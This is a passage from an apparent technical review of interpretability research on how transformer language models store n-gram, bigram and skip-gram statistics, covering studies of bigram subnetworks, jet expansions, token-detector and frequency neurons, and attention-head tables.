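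A control would run the same search with the wrong context. For each of the model's predictions, one could build the 610 rules from a different passage that ends in the same token, find the rule closest to the prediction, and record its distance and whether its top token matches the model's. Repeating this with many passages gives a baseline for how well the search does when the last token is right but the earlier ones are wrong. Only improvement over this baseline would be evidence that the earlier tokens matter. With B randomly drawn passages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so twenty passages would be enough for a test at the 5% level.

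Nguyen's appendix has no such control, and its check against a trivial rule set doesn't separate real structure from luck. The control would need no new training, and Nguyen has published the n-gram counts. Another common control, running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network, would be less informative here because nearly every rule would be far from the untrained model's flat predictions. The trained model would look better than the untrained one however much the search had helped.

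Michaelov and colleagues recalculated their n-gram probabilities from a corpus other than the one each model was trained on, and the fit hardly changed. This isn't very surprising, since two large collections of English text have a lot in common. But it means that counts can match a model's predictions without coming from the text it was trained on.

### One output, many computations

Nguyen based the three symbols loosely on attention. A + stands for a token that receives attention, a − for one that receives none, and a ∗ for one that the writer could swap for a similar word without changing the prediction. But the method never examines an attention head, so an optimal rule does not show what the heads did. The − is also a poor stand-in for a token that receives no attention. If a head gives no weight to "sleepy" in "the sleepy dog", "the" is still two places before "dog" in the model's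 input, but a rule that marks "sleepy" with − takes its counts from places where "the" and "dog" are adjacent.

The proof by Svete and Cotterell that transformers can represent any n-gram model also shows that different computations can produce the same outputs. One of their constructions reproduces a 4-gram model with three heads, which look at the three previous tokens. Others use fewer heads but more layers or more complicated nonlinear steps. All of these transformers assign the same probability as one another to any given text, so nobody could tell them apart from their outputs alone. Trained networks with different architectures can also closely match one another, as Michaelov and colleagues found for transformers, Mamba and RWKV.

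The model may also not select a rule at all. In a regression that included both word frequency and 5-gram probability, Michaelov and colleagues found that frequency had a separate effect. The models gave common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities would suggest. This looks more like interpolation than choosing one rule. A transformer could easily work this way, because its blocks all add to the same logits. We would then need to explain how the model weights the contributions, and the closest rule could be a misleading summary of them.

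The rules are also limited because they match literal tokens. Suppose a model reads "She flew to Lisbon for". A rule can keep "Lisbon", which restricts the count to Lisbon, or marginalize it, which also lets in "flew to pieces for". No rule can match every city and nothing else. If a model has learned what people do in cities, its predictions might be fairly close to those of both rules, but even the closer rule would be a wrong account of what the model learned. The regressions also suggest that literal n-grams leave something out. Similarity of meaning between a word and its context helped predict the models' probabilities even when the regressions included word frequency and 5-gram probability, although Michaelov and colleagues point out that there is no direct evidence that models use this similarity as such.

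### What an explanation would have to supply

To connect a rule with the network, one would first have to identify the parts that compute the statistic. For "the ∗ dog", these would include the parts that carry information about "the" to the position of "dog" and the weights that store what tends to follow that combination.

An explanation would also need a law of selection, which is a procedure that uses the context, and perhaps some of the model's internal activations, to choose the rule or mixture of rules before anyone looks at the output.

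Finally, the account should predict the results of interventions. If the prediction after "the sleepy dog" depends on "the ∗ dog", replacing "sleepy" with "brown" should barely change the prediction. Disabling the part of the model that carries information about "the" should move the prediction towards what usually follows "dog" alone. This test is demanding because the prediction must move towards a specific distribution, calculated from the counts, rather than just change.

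Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Michaelov and colleagues fitted their regressions on about 78,000 words, and the same weights worked almost as well on about 39,000 held-out words. The regressions can therefore predict in advance, which Nguyen's optimal rules can't, but they don't identify any part of a model. Conversely, a researcher could find a neuron that stores a bigram and still not know in which contexts that bigram decides the prediction.

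### Where Nguyen suggests looking

Nguyen describes turning descriptions into explanations as a next step, and he makes two suggestions relevant to it. The first is to build rules from distributional categories, which are groups of words that occur in similar contexts. A rule could then match any city, for example, but there would be many more rules to search. If every token belonged to a single category, and a rule could keep either the token or its category, a block of length k would have 2k versions. The total number of rules for up to seven tokens would rise from 610 to 7,953. Most words belong to several categories, so the real number would be higher, and it would be even more important to control for lucky matches.

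It may be possible to obtain the categories from the training data without formulating them by hand. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed the early training of transformers that consist only of attention layers. They proved that the weights stay close to certain combinations of corpus statistics for a limited number of steps. One of these statistics measures how interchangeable two tokens i and j are. Leaving out a centring term, it is

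P(i) · P(j) · Σ_k P(k before i) · P(k before j)

where P(i) is the frequency of token i and P(k before i) is the share of its occurrences that have k right before them. The sum is large when the same tokens tend to precede both. In TinyStories, the words most interchangeable with "happy" include "sad", "excited" and "scared". These are graded similarities, not sharp categories, and they come entirely from bigram counts.

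Interchangeability is one ingredient of the formula for the attention weights. When Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories with a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between the learned weights and the formulas stayed above 0.998. In Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary transformer, the relationships between tokens also matched the theory well early in training, then gradually diverged from it. So the weights do reflect something like word categories early in training, but this doesn't show whether a fully trained model uses those categories for a particular prediction.

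The other suggestion is to focus on predictions that training runs share. Nguyen expects that corpus statistics can describe or even explain these predictions, and regards the rest as noise. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five training runs for each of several Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. At the end of training, the runs agreed most on frequent tokens, function words such as determiners and prepositions, and tokens that were very easy to predict. They agreed less on rare tokens than they had at the start of training, when every run spread its probability almost evenly over all tokens.

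Restricting the search to shared predictions would therefore favour common and easy words. Many rules may fit these predictions about equally well, which would make them easy to describe but not very useful for working out which rule the model follows. The unshared predictions may also contain more than noise. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000, the runs that Fehlauer and colleagues studied diverged even though all of them were getting better at predicting text. During the same period, the models began to use context and stopped relying on word frequency alone. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different ways of using context, which an explanation should also cover. Larger models later converged again faster than smaller ones, so the proportion of shared predictions may grow with model size.

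### What a description is good for

These requirements may be too strict for a descriptive study, since a description is enough for some purposes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't apply its framework to exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, and it accepts that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose.

Descriptions of predictions are useful for comparing architectures. The measures that Michaelov and colleagues used involve only text and probabilities, so they work for Mamba, RWKV and transformers alike, whereas a circuit of attention heads might have no direct counterpart in Mamba or RWKV. Descriptions also identify patterns for later explanations to account for, such as the order in which models come to match longer and longer n-grams. Nguyen's proposed test for overfitting needs only the model's loss on short contexts.

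Vakilian and colleagues used a description to improve a model's output. They compare the model's prediction from the last 32 tokens with its prediction from the full text, and treat a large difference as a sign that the next token depends on something further back. In those cases, they raise the probability of the candidate tokens that depend on the longer context. This worked better than a standard sampling method on question-answering tasks, and they didn't need to know which heads retrieve the distant information.

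Nguyen also suggests that his rules could help trace predictions back to the training data. A match can point to candidates, such as the stories that contain ". ∗ loved to", but the model may have learned to predict "play" from other stories. Finding out would require retraining the model without the matching stories and checking whether the prediction changes. This should be feasible with a model and corpus as small as those in his main experiments.

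## Where bigram statistics are stored in the weights

The bigram is the easiest corpus statistic to look for in a transformer. A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so no attention head has to move information from other positions.

### The direct path from embedding to unembedding

Imagine a transformer with no layers at all. It embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits come from a single matrix, the product W_U W_E. This matrix has one row and one column for every vocabulary entry, and the column for token i contains the logits of everything that could follow i. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the best such a model can do is to approximate the logarithms of the bigram probabilities:

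(W_U W_E)_ji ≈ log P(j | i) + c_i

The constant c_i cancels in the softmax, so only differences within a column matter. In the Berkeley corpus, "to" follows "want" 608 times and "chinese" follows it six times. The logit for "to" should therefore be higher than the logit for "chinese" by ln(608/6), or about 4.6.

The table can't be exact. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports about 130 million different ones in a large collection of web text. But the vectors in GPT-2 small have only 768 dimensions, so each column of W_U W_E has to be a combination of the same 768 patterns, and tokens share statistics whether or not similar tokens follow them.

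In a transformer with layers, the direct path is still one term in the sum that makes up the logits. The other terms also predict some of the bigram statistics, and Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path as supplying the rest. It often seems to cover pairs that no general grammatical rule would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

The analysis of early training by Im and colleagues shows how such a table can arise. A model whose weights are all close to zero gives each of the |V| tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, 1/|V|. The first training steps then raise the logit of j after i in proportion to

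P(i) · (P(j | i) − 1/|V|)

The bracket is the difference between how often j follows i and how often it would if all tokens were equally likely. Because of the factor P(i), the entries for common tokens grow fastest. In the attention-only transformers the theory covers, the output matrix stays close to a multiple of this table early in training. The whole table fits because these models have a separate dimension in the stream for every token. Ordinary transformers have far fewer dimensions, but they also have MLP blocks.

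### Searching for a bigram subnetwork

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for bigram statistics in ordinary trained transformers. They define a bigram subnetwork as a subset of the weights that reproduces bigram predictions when all the other weights are set to zero. To find one, they froze the model and trained a mask over it. Each weight θ gets a number m, and the masked model uses

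sigmoid(m/τ) · θ

in place of θ. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. During training the temperature τ shrinks, which pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, until nearly every weight is either in or out. With P for the bigram distribution, x for the input text, M for the mask and |M| for the number of its entries, training minimizes

CrossEntropy(P(x), MaskedModel_M(x)) + λ · ‖M‖₁ / |M|

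The first term is small when the masked model predicts the same distribution as the bigram counts. The second penalizes every weight the mask keeps, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. The mask covers only the attention and MLP blocks, so every subnetwork includes the embeddings, the unembeddings and the normalization parameters.

Chang and Bergen applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and to GPT-2 models with up to 774 million. They compared surprisals, where a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. For every model, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated with the bigram model's at above 0.95. The table shows results for four of the models, listing the full model, the best subnetwork, and a much sparser subnetwork that does nearly as well.

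| model | full model | best subnetwork | sparse subnetwork | weights in the sparse subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 7.2 million (8.5%) |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 1.4 million (0.17%) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.9 million (1.1%) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.7 million (0.10%) |

The correlation improves as more weights are allowed, up to about 10 million weights, and then levels off. This point is roughly the same for small and large models, so the share of weights needed for bigrams falls as the network grows.

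The percentages leave out the embeddings. Pythia 1B has about 200 million parameters outside the mask, nearly all of them in the embedding and unembedding matrices, and the 0.17% is in addition to these. The correlation is high if both models give relatively low probabilities to the same tokens, even if the probabilities differ in size, and it considers only the token that actually came next. The variational distance from Nguyen's study would be a stricter test.

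### A turn in the first layer

In Pythia 1B, the first MLP block contains more of the subnetwork than any other block at every stage of training. By the end of training, MLP blocks hold 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights and attention blocks hold 17.9%. Most of these attention weights are in the value and output matrices. The query and key matrices, which determine the positions a head attends to, hold only 6.3% of the subnetwork. This makes sense because a bigram prediction depends only on the current token.

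Other studies suggest that the first MLP block has a special role. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found many neurons, mostly in the first two layers, that activate only for one word or part of a word. The paper describes them as an "extended" embedding, which adds information about the token that the embedding matrix has no room for. Im and colleagues compared the token representations in early versions of Pythia-1.4B with and without each layer's MLP output, and found a clear difference only in the first layer.

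To see what the first layer does, Chang and Bergen fitted two linear maps for each layer, one from its activations to the original token embeddings and one from its activations to those just before the unembedding. They measured how much each map rotates the activations by taking the median angle of its complex eigenvalues. A small angle to the embeddings means that the stream still mainly represents the current token, while a small angle to the activations before the unembedding means that it is closer to representing the next one.

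In GPT-2 large, the first layer increases the angle to the embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduces the angle to the output from 70.5 to 46.3. No later layer makes such a sharp turn. The bigram subnetwork of Pythia 160M makes a similar turn by itself, increasing the angle to the embeddings from 0 to 47.0 degrees and reducing the angle to the output from 68.5 to 34.5. The effect is weaker in the subnetwork of Pythia 1B. As a control, Chang and Bergen drew random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each block, and these reproduced much less of the turn.

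The sparse subnetwork of Pythia 1B also reproduced much of the full model's pattern of similarity between layers' activations, including the break after the embeddings. In the random subnetwork, the activations looked almost the same at all layers because so few weights remained that they passed through nearly unchanged.

### What happens when the subnetwork is removed

The full model's predictions resemble bigrams most closely early in training and then move away from them, as earlier studies of training also found. The bigram subnetwork remains after this shift. In Pythia 1B, it reaches its best correlation at around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full model is closest to bigrams. It then becomes less compact. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights can reach an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that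 the model partly reuses these weights for more nuanced predictions.

The ablation test set the weights in the bigram subnetwork to zero and left the others unchanged. The model's loss on held-out text rose sharply, whereas removing a random subnetwork with the same number of weights per block had almost no effect. Given the opening "This is a sentence that", Pythia 1B continued in fluent English after a random subnetwork was removed, while GPT-2 large produced only line breaks after its bigram subnetwork was removed.

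A second comparison is with "optimal subnetworks", which come from the same kind of mask training, except that the target is the full model's own output. When the penalty allows only a few weights, the optimal subnetworks behave more like a bigram model than like the full model. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork contains 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. This share ranges from 14.3% in GPT-2 small to 61.4% in Pythia 160M. Removing the bigram subnetwork damages the model about as much as removing a slightly larger optimal subnetwork.

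The model clearly depends on these weights, but it is less clear that it depends on them for bigrams. If the subnetwork stored only bigram statistics, removing it should erase those statistics and leave the model's other abilities intact, but the ablated model can't produce text at all. This may be because later layers depend on input in the form that the first MLP block produces. Removing that block's most important weights would then disable everything downstream, whatever the weights had stored.

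### Does the mask find the subnetwork or build it?

Mask training never changes a weight, but it chooses from an enormous number of subsets of the weights. Some subset might produce bigram predictions even if the model itself never computes them. Choosing 1.4 million weights out of 805 million can by itself encode up to about 15 million bits, and a mask that is free to keep or drop every weight can encode up to 805 million bits.

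Chang and Bergen tested this by training masks on models with random weights. The table gives the correlations with bigram surprisals. All the masks here were trained without the sparsity penalty, and such masks typically keep about half of the weights.

| model | trained model | all weights random | random blocks, trained embeddings | trained embeddings, no blocks | trained embeddings and a fitted linear map |
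|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 | 0.680 | 0.921 |

The third column is troubling because a mask over completely random blocks does as well as a mask over trained ones when the embeddings come from the trained model. The random blocks have learned nothing about bigrams, so the mask must have built that part of the computation. The embeddings seem to contain most of the bigram information, but the direct path is not enough, since the embeddings alone don't produce good bigram predictions. In Pythia 1B and the retrained GPT-2 small, even a single fitted linear map can extract that information.

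Chang and Bergen acknowledge that the subnetworks exist largely because of the trained embeddings. But they argue that the subnetworks in trained models aren't arbitrary, because they reproduce the turn in the first layer and overlap with the optimal subnetworks, and because removing them does great damage. They don't claim that a full model makes a hidden bigram prediction in its early layers, or that no other set of weights would work. They also note that the masks concentrate on the first MLP block even when all the weights are random, perhaps because early layers receive larger gradients.

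That last result weakens the evidence from location, since a bias in the method would look the same as a property of the model. The overlap with optimal subnetworks has a similar problem, because both masks come from the same training procedure, which might select, for instance, unusually large weights. The random subnetworks have the same number of weights per block as the bigram subnetwork, but they aren't matched for weight size, and removing large weights would probably do more damage. A control matched for weight size would settle this with fairly little effort.

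The sparse subnetworks are stronger evidence that the trained blocks store bigrams. A mask with 15 million bits can encode much less than one with 805 million, and sparse masks produced weaker bigram predictions in fully random models than in trained ones. But the experiment with random blocks and trained embeddings used only unpenalized masks. If 1.4 million weights from random blocks could also reach 0.959 in Pythia 1B, there would be little reason to think that the trained blocks store bigrams. If the random blocks needed many times more weights, the sparse subnetwork would be good evidence that the trained blocks do store them.

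### Building up from bigrams

Even a partly constructed subnetwork could be a useful starting point. Researchers usually test a circuit by removing it from the full model or by running it with everything else removed. In the full model, the circuit may depend on parts that nobody understands, and on its own it may lack the inputs it needs. Chang and Bergen propose adding circuits to the bigram subnetwork instead, because its behaviour is known for every possible input.

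The bigram subnetwork predicts what usually follows "dog", while the rule "the ∗ dog" from Nguyen's grammar also uses the fact that "the" came two places earlier. To test whether certain attention weights bring in that information, a researcher could switch them on and check whether the prediction moves from P(w | dog) towards P(w | the ∗ dog). Both distributions can be calculated from the corpus. A circuit that passes this test would be sufficient for the rule when combined with the bigram subnetwork. Researchers could then add more circuits and measure how much of the full model's performance the combined circuits account for.

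Chang and Bergen published their subnetworks for this purpose but did not add any circuits to them. A circuit could also fail the test for the wrong reason if it needs a feature that the mask removed.

### Reading a bigram table without any text

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, read bigrams from the weights without training anything. The method has no bigram target, so the bigrams it finds can't be a product of fitting to one.

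The idea is to split the model into paths from input to output and keep those that depend only on the current token. Consider one layer, with e for the token's embedding, A for the attention block and F for the MLP block. The stream after the layer is

e + A(e) + F(e + A(e))

The attention output A(e) also depends on earlier tokens. The last term is the difficulty, because F is nonlinear and its two inputs can't simply be separated. The simplest expansion replaces it with a weighted average,

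F(e + A(e)) ≈ w₁ F(e) + w₂ F(A(e)), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

More accurate versions add derivatives of F, as a Taylor series does. A jet is the function that such a truncated series defines. Applying the same step to every block, and to the normalization before the unembedding, gives

logits = sum of the paths + remainder

A network with L blocks can have 2^L paths. The equation is always exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the paths leave out.

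A path that skips every attention block depends only on the current token, so one can run it on each vocabulary entry and record the results as a bigram table, without needing any text. The shortest such path is the direct path, this time with the final normalization included. Chen and colleagues, who ignored positional information, also used paths through a single MLP block.

Chen and colleagues applied this to OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers saved it at many points in training. At the start, the strongest pairs were nonsense such as "ICUirling". "At least" ranked first by step 200,000 but had dropped to eighth by step 555,000, behind pairs such as "its own" and "make sure". They suggest that the model had meanwhile seen more of the other words that can follow "at".

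Some paths have a recognizable function. In Llama-2 7B, the path through MLP block 18 favours the endings "-ing" and "-ity". Ablating this block lowered the logits for these endings by 9.69 and 11.93. This supports the reading of the table, although the researchers call their intervention experiments preliminary. Block 6 also promotes "-ing", so the statistic isn't stored in one block.

The tables can also be used to compare models. The chat version of Llama-2 was trained further on human feedback, which reduced its score on a standard toxicity test from 21.25 to 0. But in the bigram tables, the probability of a list of toxic word pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. With the most explicit prompts, the chat version still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. The associations apparently remained in the weights, and the training must have changed mainly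 how other parts of the model respond to them.

Chen and colleagues compared some expansions with the full output of several GPT models on 100 sentences and found that the cosine similarity of the logits was often close to 1. This doesn't show that the bigram tables are accurate, because those expansions used the models' activations on the sentences, including the effects of attention, and a bigram table leaves all of that in the remainder. A longer series doesn't guarantee a smaller remainder, and different choices of weights w give different paths, so Chen and colleagues describe their method as a way of rewriting a model rather than approximating it. Extracting the table for Pythia 1B and comparing it with the predictions of Chang and Bergen's subnetwork would be a useful check on both methods, since they have different weaknesses.

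### Neurons that detect words and word sequences

A bigram table could also be spread across individual neurons, each responsible for a few tokens. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found such neurons in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time one of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. They also found neurons for particular bigrams and trigrams, which could serve as the first half of a longer n-gram rule.

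One detector in the largest model activates on "weather" and its variants. Its output weights promote "patterns" and "conditions", as a bigram table would, but also suppress "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors suppress their own triggers in this way. The residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one, so the model has to remove the current token along the way. This suppression fits the turn from current token to next token that Chang and Bergen measured.

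The two studies disagree somewhat about where bigram statistics are stored. Voita and colleagues found detectors spread over many layers in the first half of the network, with each layer covering largely different tokens. In the 66-billion-parameter model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. Chang and Bergen's subnetworks are concentrated in the first MLP block. The studies used different models, and a search for the smallest sufficient subnetwork may well leave out detectors in later layers. Voita and colleagues examined activations and weights but did not ablate the detectors, so their study doesn't show how much the predictions depend on them.

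### Neurons that adjust for word frequency

The last step of classical backoff is the unigram distribution, and some neurons directly shift a model's predictions toward or away from it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that Pythia 410M's predictions are closer to plain word frequencies when the model is less certain. They then looked for neurons in the last layer that cause such shifts.

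To test whether a neuron acts through token frequency, they fixed it at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the ablation while holding constant the part of the logits that is proportional to log frequency. If most of the effect on the loss disappeared, the neuron must have been acting through token frequency. They called these neurons token frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

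Such a neuron adds a multiple c of log P(w) to the logit of each token w, where P(w) is the token's frequency in the corpus. If p(w) is the probability before this, the new probability is

p′(w) ∝ p(w) · P(w)^c

This differs from the interpolation in classical models, which adds a share of the unigram distribution and so always gives a common word some probability. With multiplication, a common word remains very unlikely if the rest of the model gives it almost no probability.

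The sign of c can be surprising. When its activation rises, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves the output towards the unigram distribution by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. Michaelov and colleagues found a similar bias in regressions on model outputs, where models favour common words more than 5-gram counts predict.

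This is a small part of what we would need for a law of selection. The neuron's activation varies with the context, its effect on the output is known, and ablating it changes the output's distance from the unigram distribution. To predict the shift in advance, we would also need to know what in the context determines the activation.

Rare tokens may depend on a special group of neurons. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) ablated last-layer neurons one at a time in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. About 1% of the neurons affected the loss on rare tokens much more than the trend among the other neurons would suggest. They found no such group for common tokens. The influential neurons tended to activate together but were scattered through the layer, and the study found no attention heads dedicated to supplying them. The result excludes the very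 rarest tokens, which behaved inconsistently.

These studies of frequency examine only neurons and outputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out this gap and tests whether methods for finding whole circuits give different results for common and rare words.

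## Reading skip-gram, absence and counting rules out of attention heads

Unlike a bigram, a rule such as "the ∗ dog" needs an attention head to bring in the earlier word. The simplest transformer that can do this has one attention layer and no MLP blocks. Elhage and colleagues trained such models and showed how to read word-sequence rules from their weights.

### Two tables for each head

The logits of a one-layer model are the sum of the direct path and a contribution from each head. Write t_j for the token at position j, encoded as a vector with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The logits at position i are then

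W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j a_h(i, j) · (W_U W_OV,h W_E) t_j

where h runs over the heads. The first term is a bigram table. Each head adds two more tables, both with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. The QK table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, contains the score with which a current token B attends to an earlier token A. The OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, contains the amount by which attending to A raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token C. If B gives A a high score and A strongly promotes C, the head follows the rule "A … B, so C". Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, since it involves three tokens and can skip any number of others after the first.

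In one example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", the head promotes "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. But most heads use much of their capacity for copying. The tokenizer often has a single token for a name such as "Ralph" when it follows a space, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. When the current token is "R", some heads attend to an earlier "Ralph" and promote "alph". In one model, 10 of the 12 heads seemed to be copying heads, judging by the eigenvalues of their OV tables. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits.

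With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand these models the way one might understand a huge linear regression or a database, where the procedure is clear but there is too much content to keep in mind. Single entries can also mislead, because a head may ignore a token that another head already handles.

### Phrases that a head can't keep apart

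The boost that a head gives to the next token C is the product

a(B, A) · V(A, C)

where a(B, A) is the attention from B to A and V is the OV table. No factor contains both B and C. Suppose a head learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It has to attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and "keep" has to promote both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The ratio of the boosts for "mind" and "bay" is V(keep, mind) / V(keep, bay), whichever preposition comes before them.

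Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the tables and call them bugs, although they think the factored form is probably a good tradeoff for the model overall. Storing a separate number for every combination of three tokens would take about 125 trillion entries.

In *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) explain why training can't easily remove the bug from a single head. More attention from "in" to "keep" promotes "bay" as well as "mind". Making "keep" promote "mind" more strongly makes "keep … at bay" less likely. They propose a form of attention that scores three tokens together, so that "in", "keep" and "deadline" could jointly promote "mind" in "keep the deadline in". The computation needed to do this directly grows with the cube of the text's length, though they also give an approximation that needs less.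 Their argument about the bug is theoretical, and they don't test it on trained heads.

An ordinary transformer has other ways to limit the effect of these bugs. The direct path can favour "mind" over "bay" after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier. Two heads could also split the task, one attending to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at". Elhage and colleagues expect larger models to partly mask the bugs, but they didn't measure how much the bugs worsen predictions, even in their small models.

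"Keep it in bay" hardly ever occurs in English, so corpus counts would give no reason to expect a model to favour it. But someone who had read the two tables derived from the weights could predict this bug before running the model.

### Competition for attention

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. Some researchers took this as a mathematical claim and objected that it is false, because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the others.

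Suppose a head attends to ten tokens, one with a score of 2 and the rest with 0. Softmax gives the first token a weight of e²/(e² + 9), or 0.45. Adding an eleventh token with a score of 4 lowers that weight to 0.10. The skip-trigram's entries in the tables haven't changed, but its effect is less than a quarter as large.

This competition lets a one-layer model do things that no list of skip-trigrams can. Consider a toy language with four sequences, "r x = 1", "s y = 1", "r y = 0" and "s x = 0", in which the model has to predict the last token. A list of skip-trigrams gives every earlier token a fixed contribution g to the logit of "1" minus the logit of "0", and the "=" adds a constant b. To get all four sequences right, it would need

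g(r) + g(x) + b > 0 and g(s) + g(y) + b > 0

g(r) + g(y) + b < 0 and g(s) + g(x) + b < 0

The two sums in the first line add up to the same total as the two in the second, so this total would have to be both positive and negative. Two attention heads can solve the task, however. One head attends almost entirely to "s" if it is present and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second token and promotes "1" for "x" and "0" for "y". The other head writes nothing if "r" is present, and otherwise promotes "0" for "x" and "1" for "y".

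Defenders of the skip-trigram account reply that it already allows for this. Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the earlier tokens, because softmax normalizes over them. On this view, skip-trigrams are still the right units, provided one remembers that they compete. The scores also apply to contexts that rarely occur, whereas a summary of which tokens get the most attention in ordinary text might fail on unusual input.

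The critics mainly worry that nobody can tell what an entry does without knowing the other entries and the texts the model processes. Suppose a head's largest entries are all about news stories, but a semicolon attracts nearly all of its attention and makes it output nothing. The head would then do almost nothing in most computer code, and a list of its strongest skip-trigrams wouldn't show this.

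A theorem by Ustaomeroglu and Qu helps trace the disagreement to softmax. They study linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, and prove that one layer can represent any sum of pairwise effects between tokens if it has as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Its output is always a sum of this kind, so without softmax a list of skip-trigrams would be complete. With softmax, the tables still determine everything a one-layer model does (apart from the effects of position), but only when combined with the normalization. The critics are therefore right that the list is incomplete, though the weights do contain the whole computation, as the defenders say.

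Competition also matters for rule selection. Attention weights sum to 1, like the interpolation weights in classical n-gram models, but they mix contributions to the logits rather than probabilities. Each head computes these weights from the context before the model produces any output, and this sets how much each of the head's own rules counts.

### From tokens to features

Friedman and colleagues looked for skip-gram rules and signs of competition in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the first layer, the residual stream at a position contains much more than the current token, so a table over tokens no longer describes a head's input. They therefore replaced tokens with features from sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually interpret these features by reading the passages that activate them most, which is subjective and can suggest the wrong pattern. Friedman and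 colleagues instead wanted explicit rules for when a feature activates.

They used one autoencoder for what a head reads and another for what it writes. The first represents the stream at position j as x_j ≈ Σ_k f_k(x_j) d_k, where d_k is the direction of feature k and f_k(x_j) its strength. The second, trained on the head's output, measures each of its own features with a vector u. Substituting the first into the attention formulas gives

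activation of u at i = σ( Σ_j a(i, j) Σ_k f_k(x_j) · value(k) )

a(i, j) ∝ exp( Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_i) f_k(x_j) · attn(q, k) )

value(k) = uᵀ W_V d_k and attn(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_QK d_k

Here σ sets negative numbers to zero, and W_V is the part of W_OV that reads from the attended position. The formulas leave out the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The index q stands for "query" features at the current position, and k for "key" features at the position the head attends to. A high attn(q, k) means q makes the head attend to k, and a high value(k) means k activates the output feature. If both are high, the head implements the skip-gram rule "k … q, so u".

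The autoencoder for the stream has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of q and k. To narrow them down, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs in two ways. The first multiplies the two scores and needs only the weights. The second attaches a multiplier of 1 to each attention score and measures, on a small sample of text, how quickly the output feature's activation changes as the multiplier changes.

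In the first layer, one can translate the features back into tokens. One feature activates on "then" in passages such as "If that's his attitude, then". Its top pair has the key "If", with a value score of 0.139, and the query "then", with an attention score of 0.132. The list of pairs also contains "Both" followed by the word fragment "én", which can hardly matter in English text. One can't tell from the weights alone how rarely a pair occurs, which supports the critics' point about data. A second feature activates in many passages about cars and needs a longer list, with keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" and queries such as "cruise" and "seat".

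### How well the rules predict activations

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on the outputs of each of the 144 heads, using 2 billion tokens of web text. They sampled 100 features per head and tested whether skip-gram rules could predict when each was active. For each feature, they took the 100 passages that activated it most and 100 random passages in which it was inactive (the appendix gives 150 of each), and held some out for testing. The rules predict that a feature is active if at least one of its pairs matches, meaning that q is the current token and k appears there or anywhere earlier.

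Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

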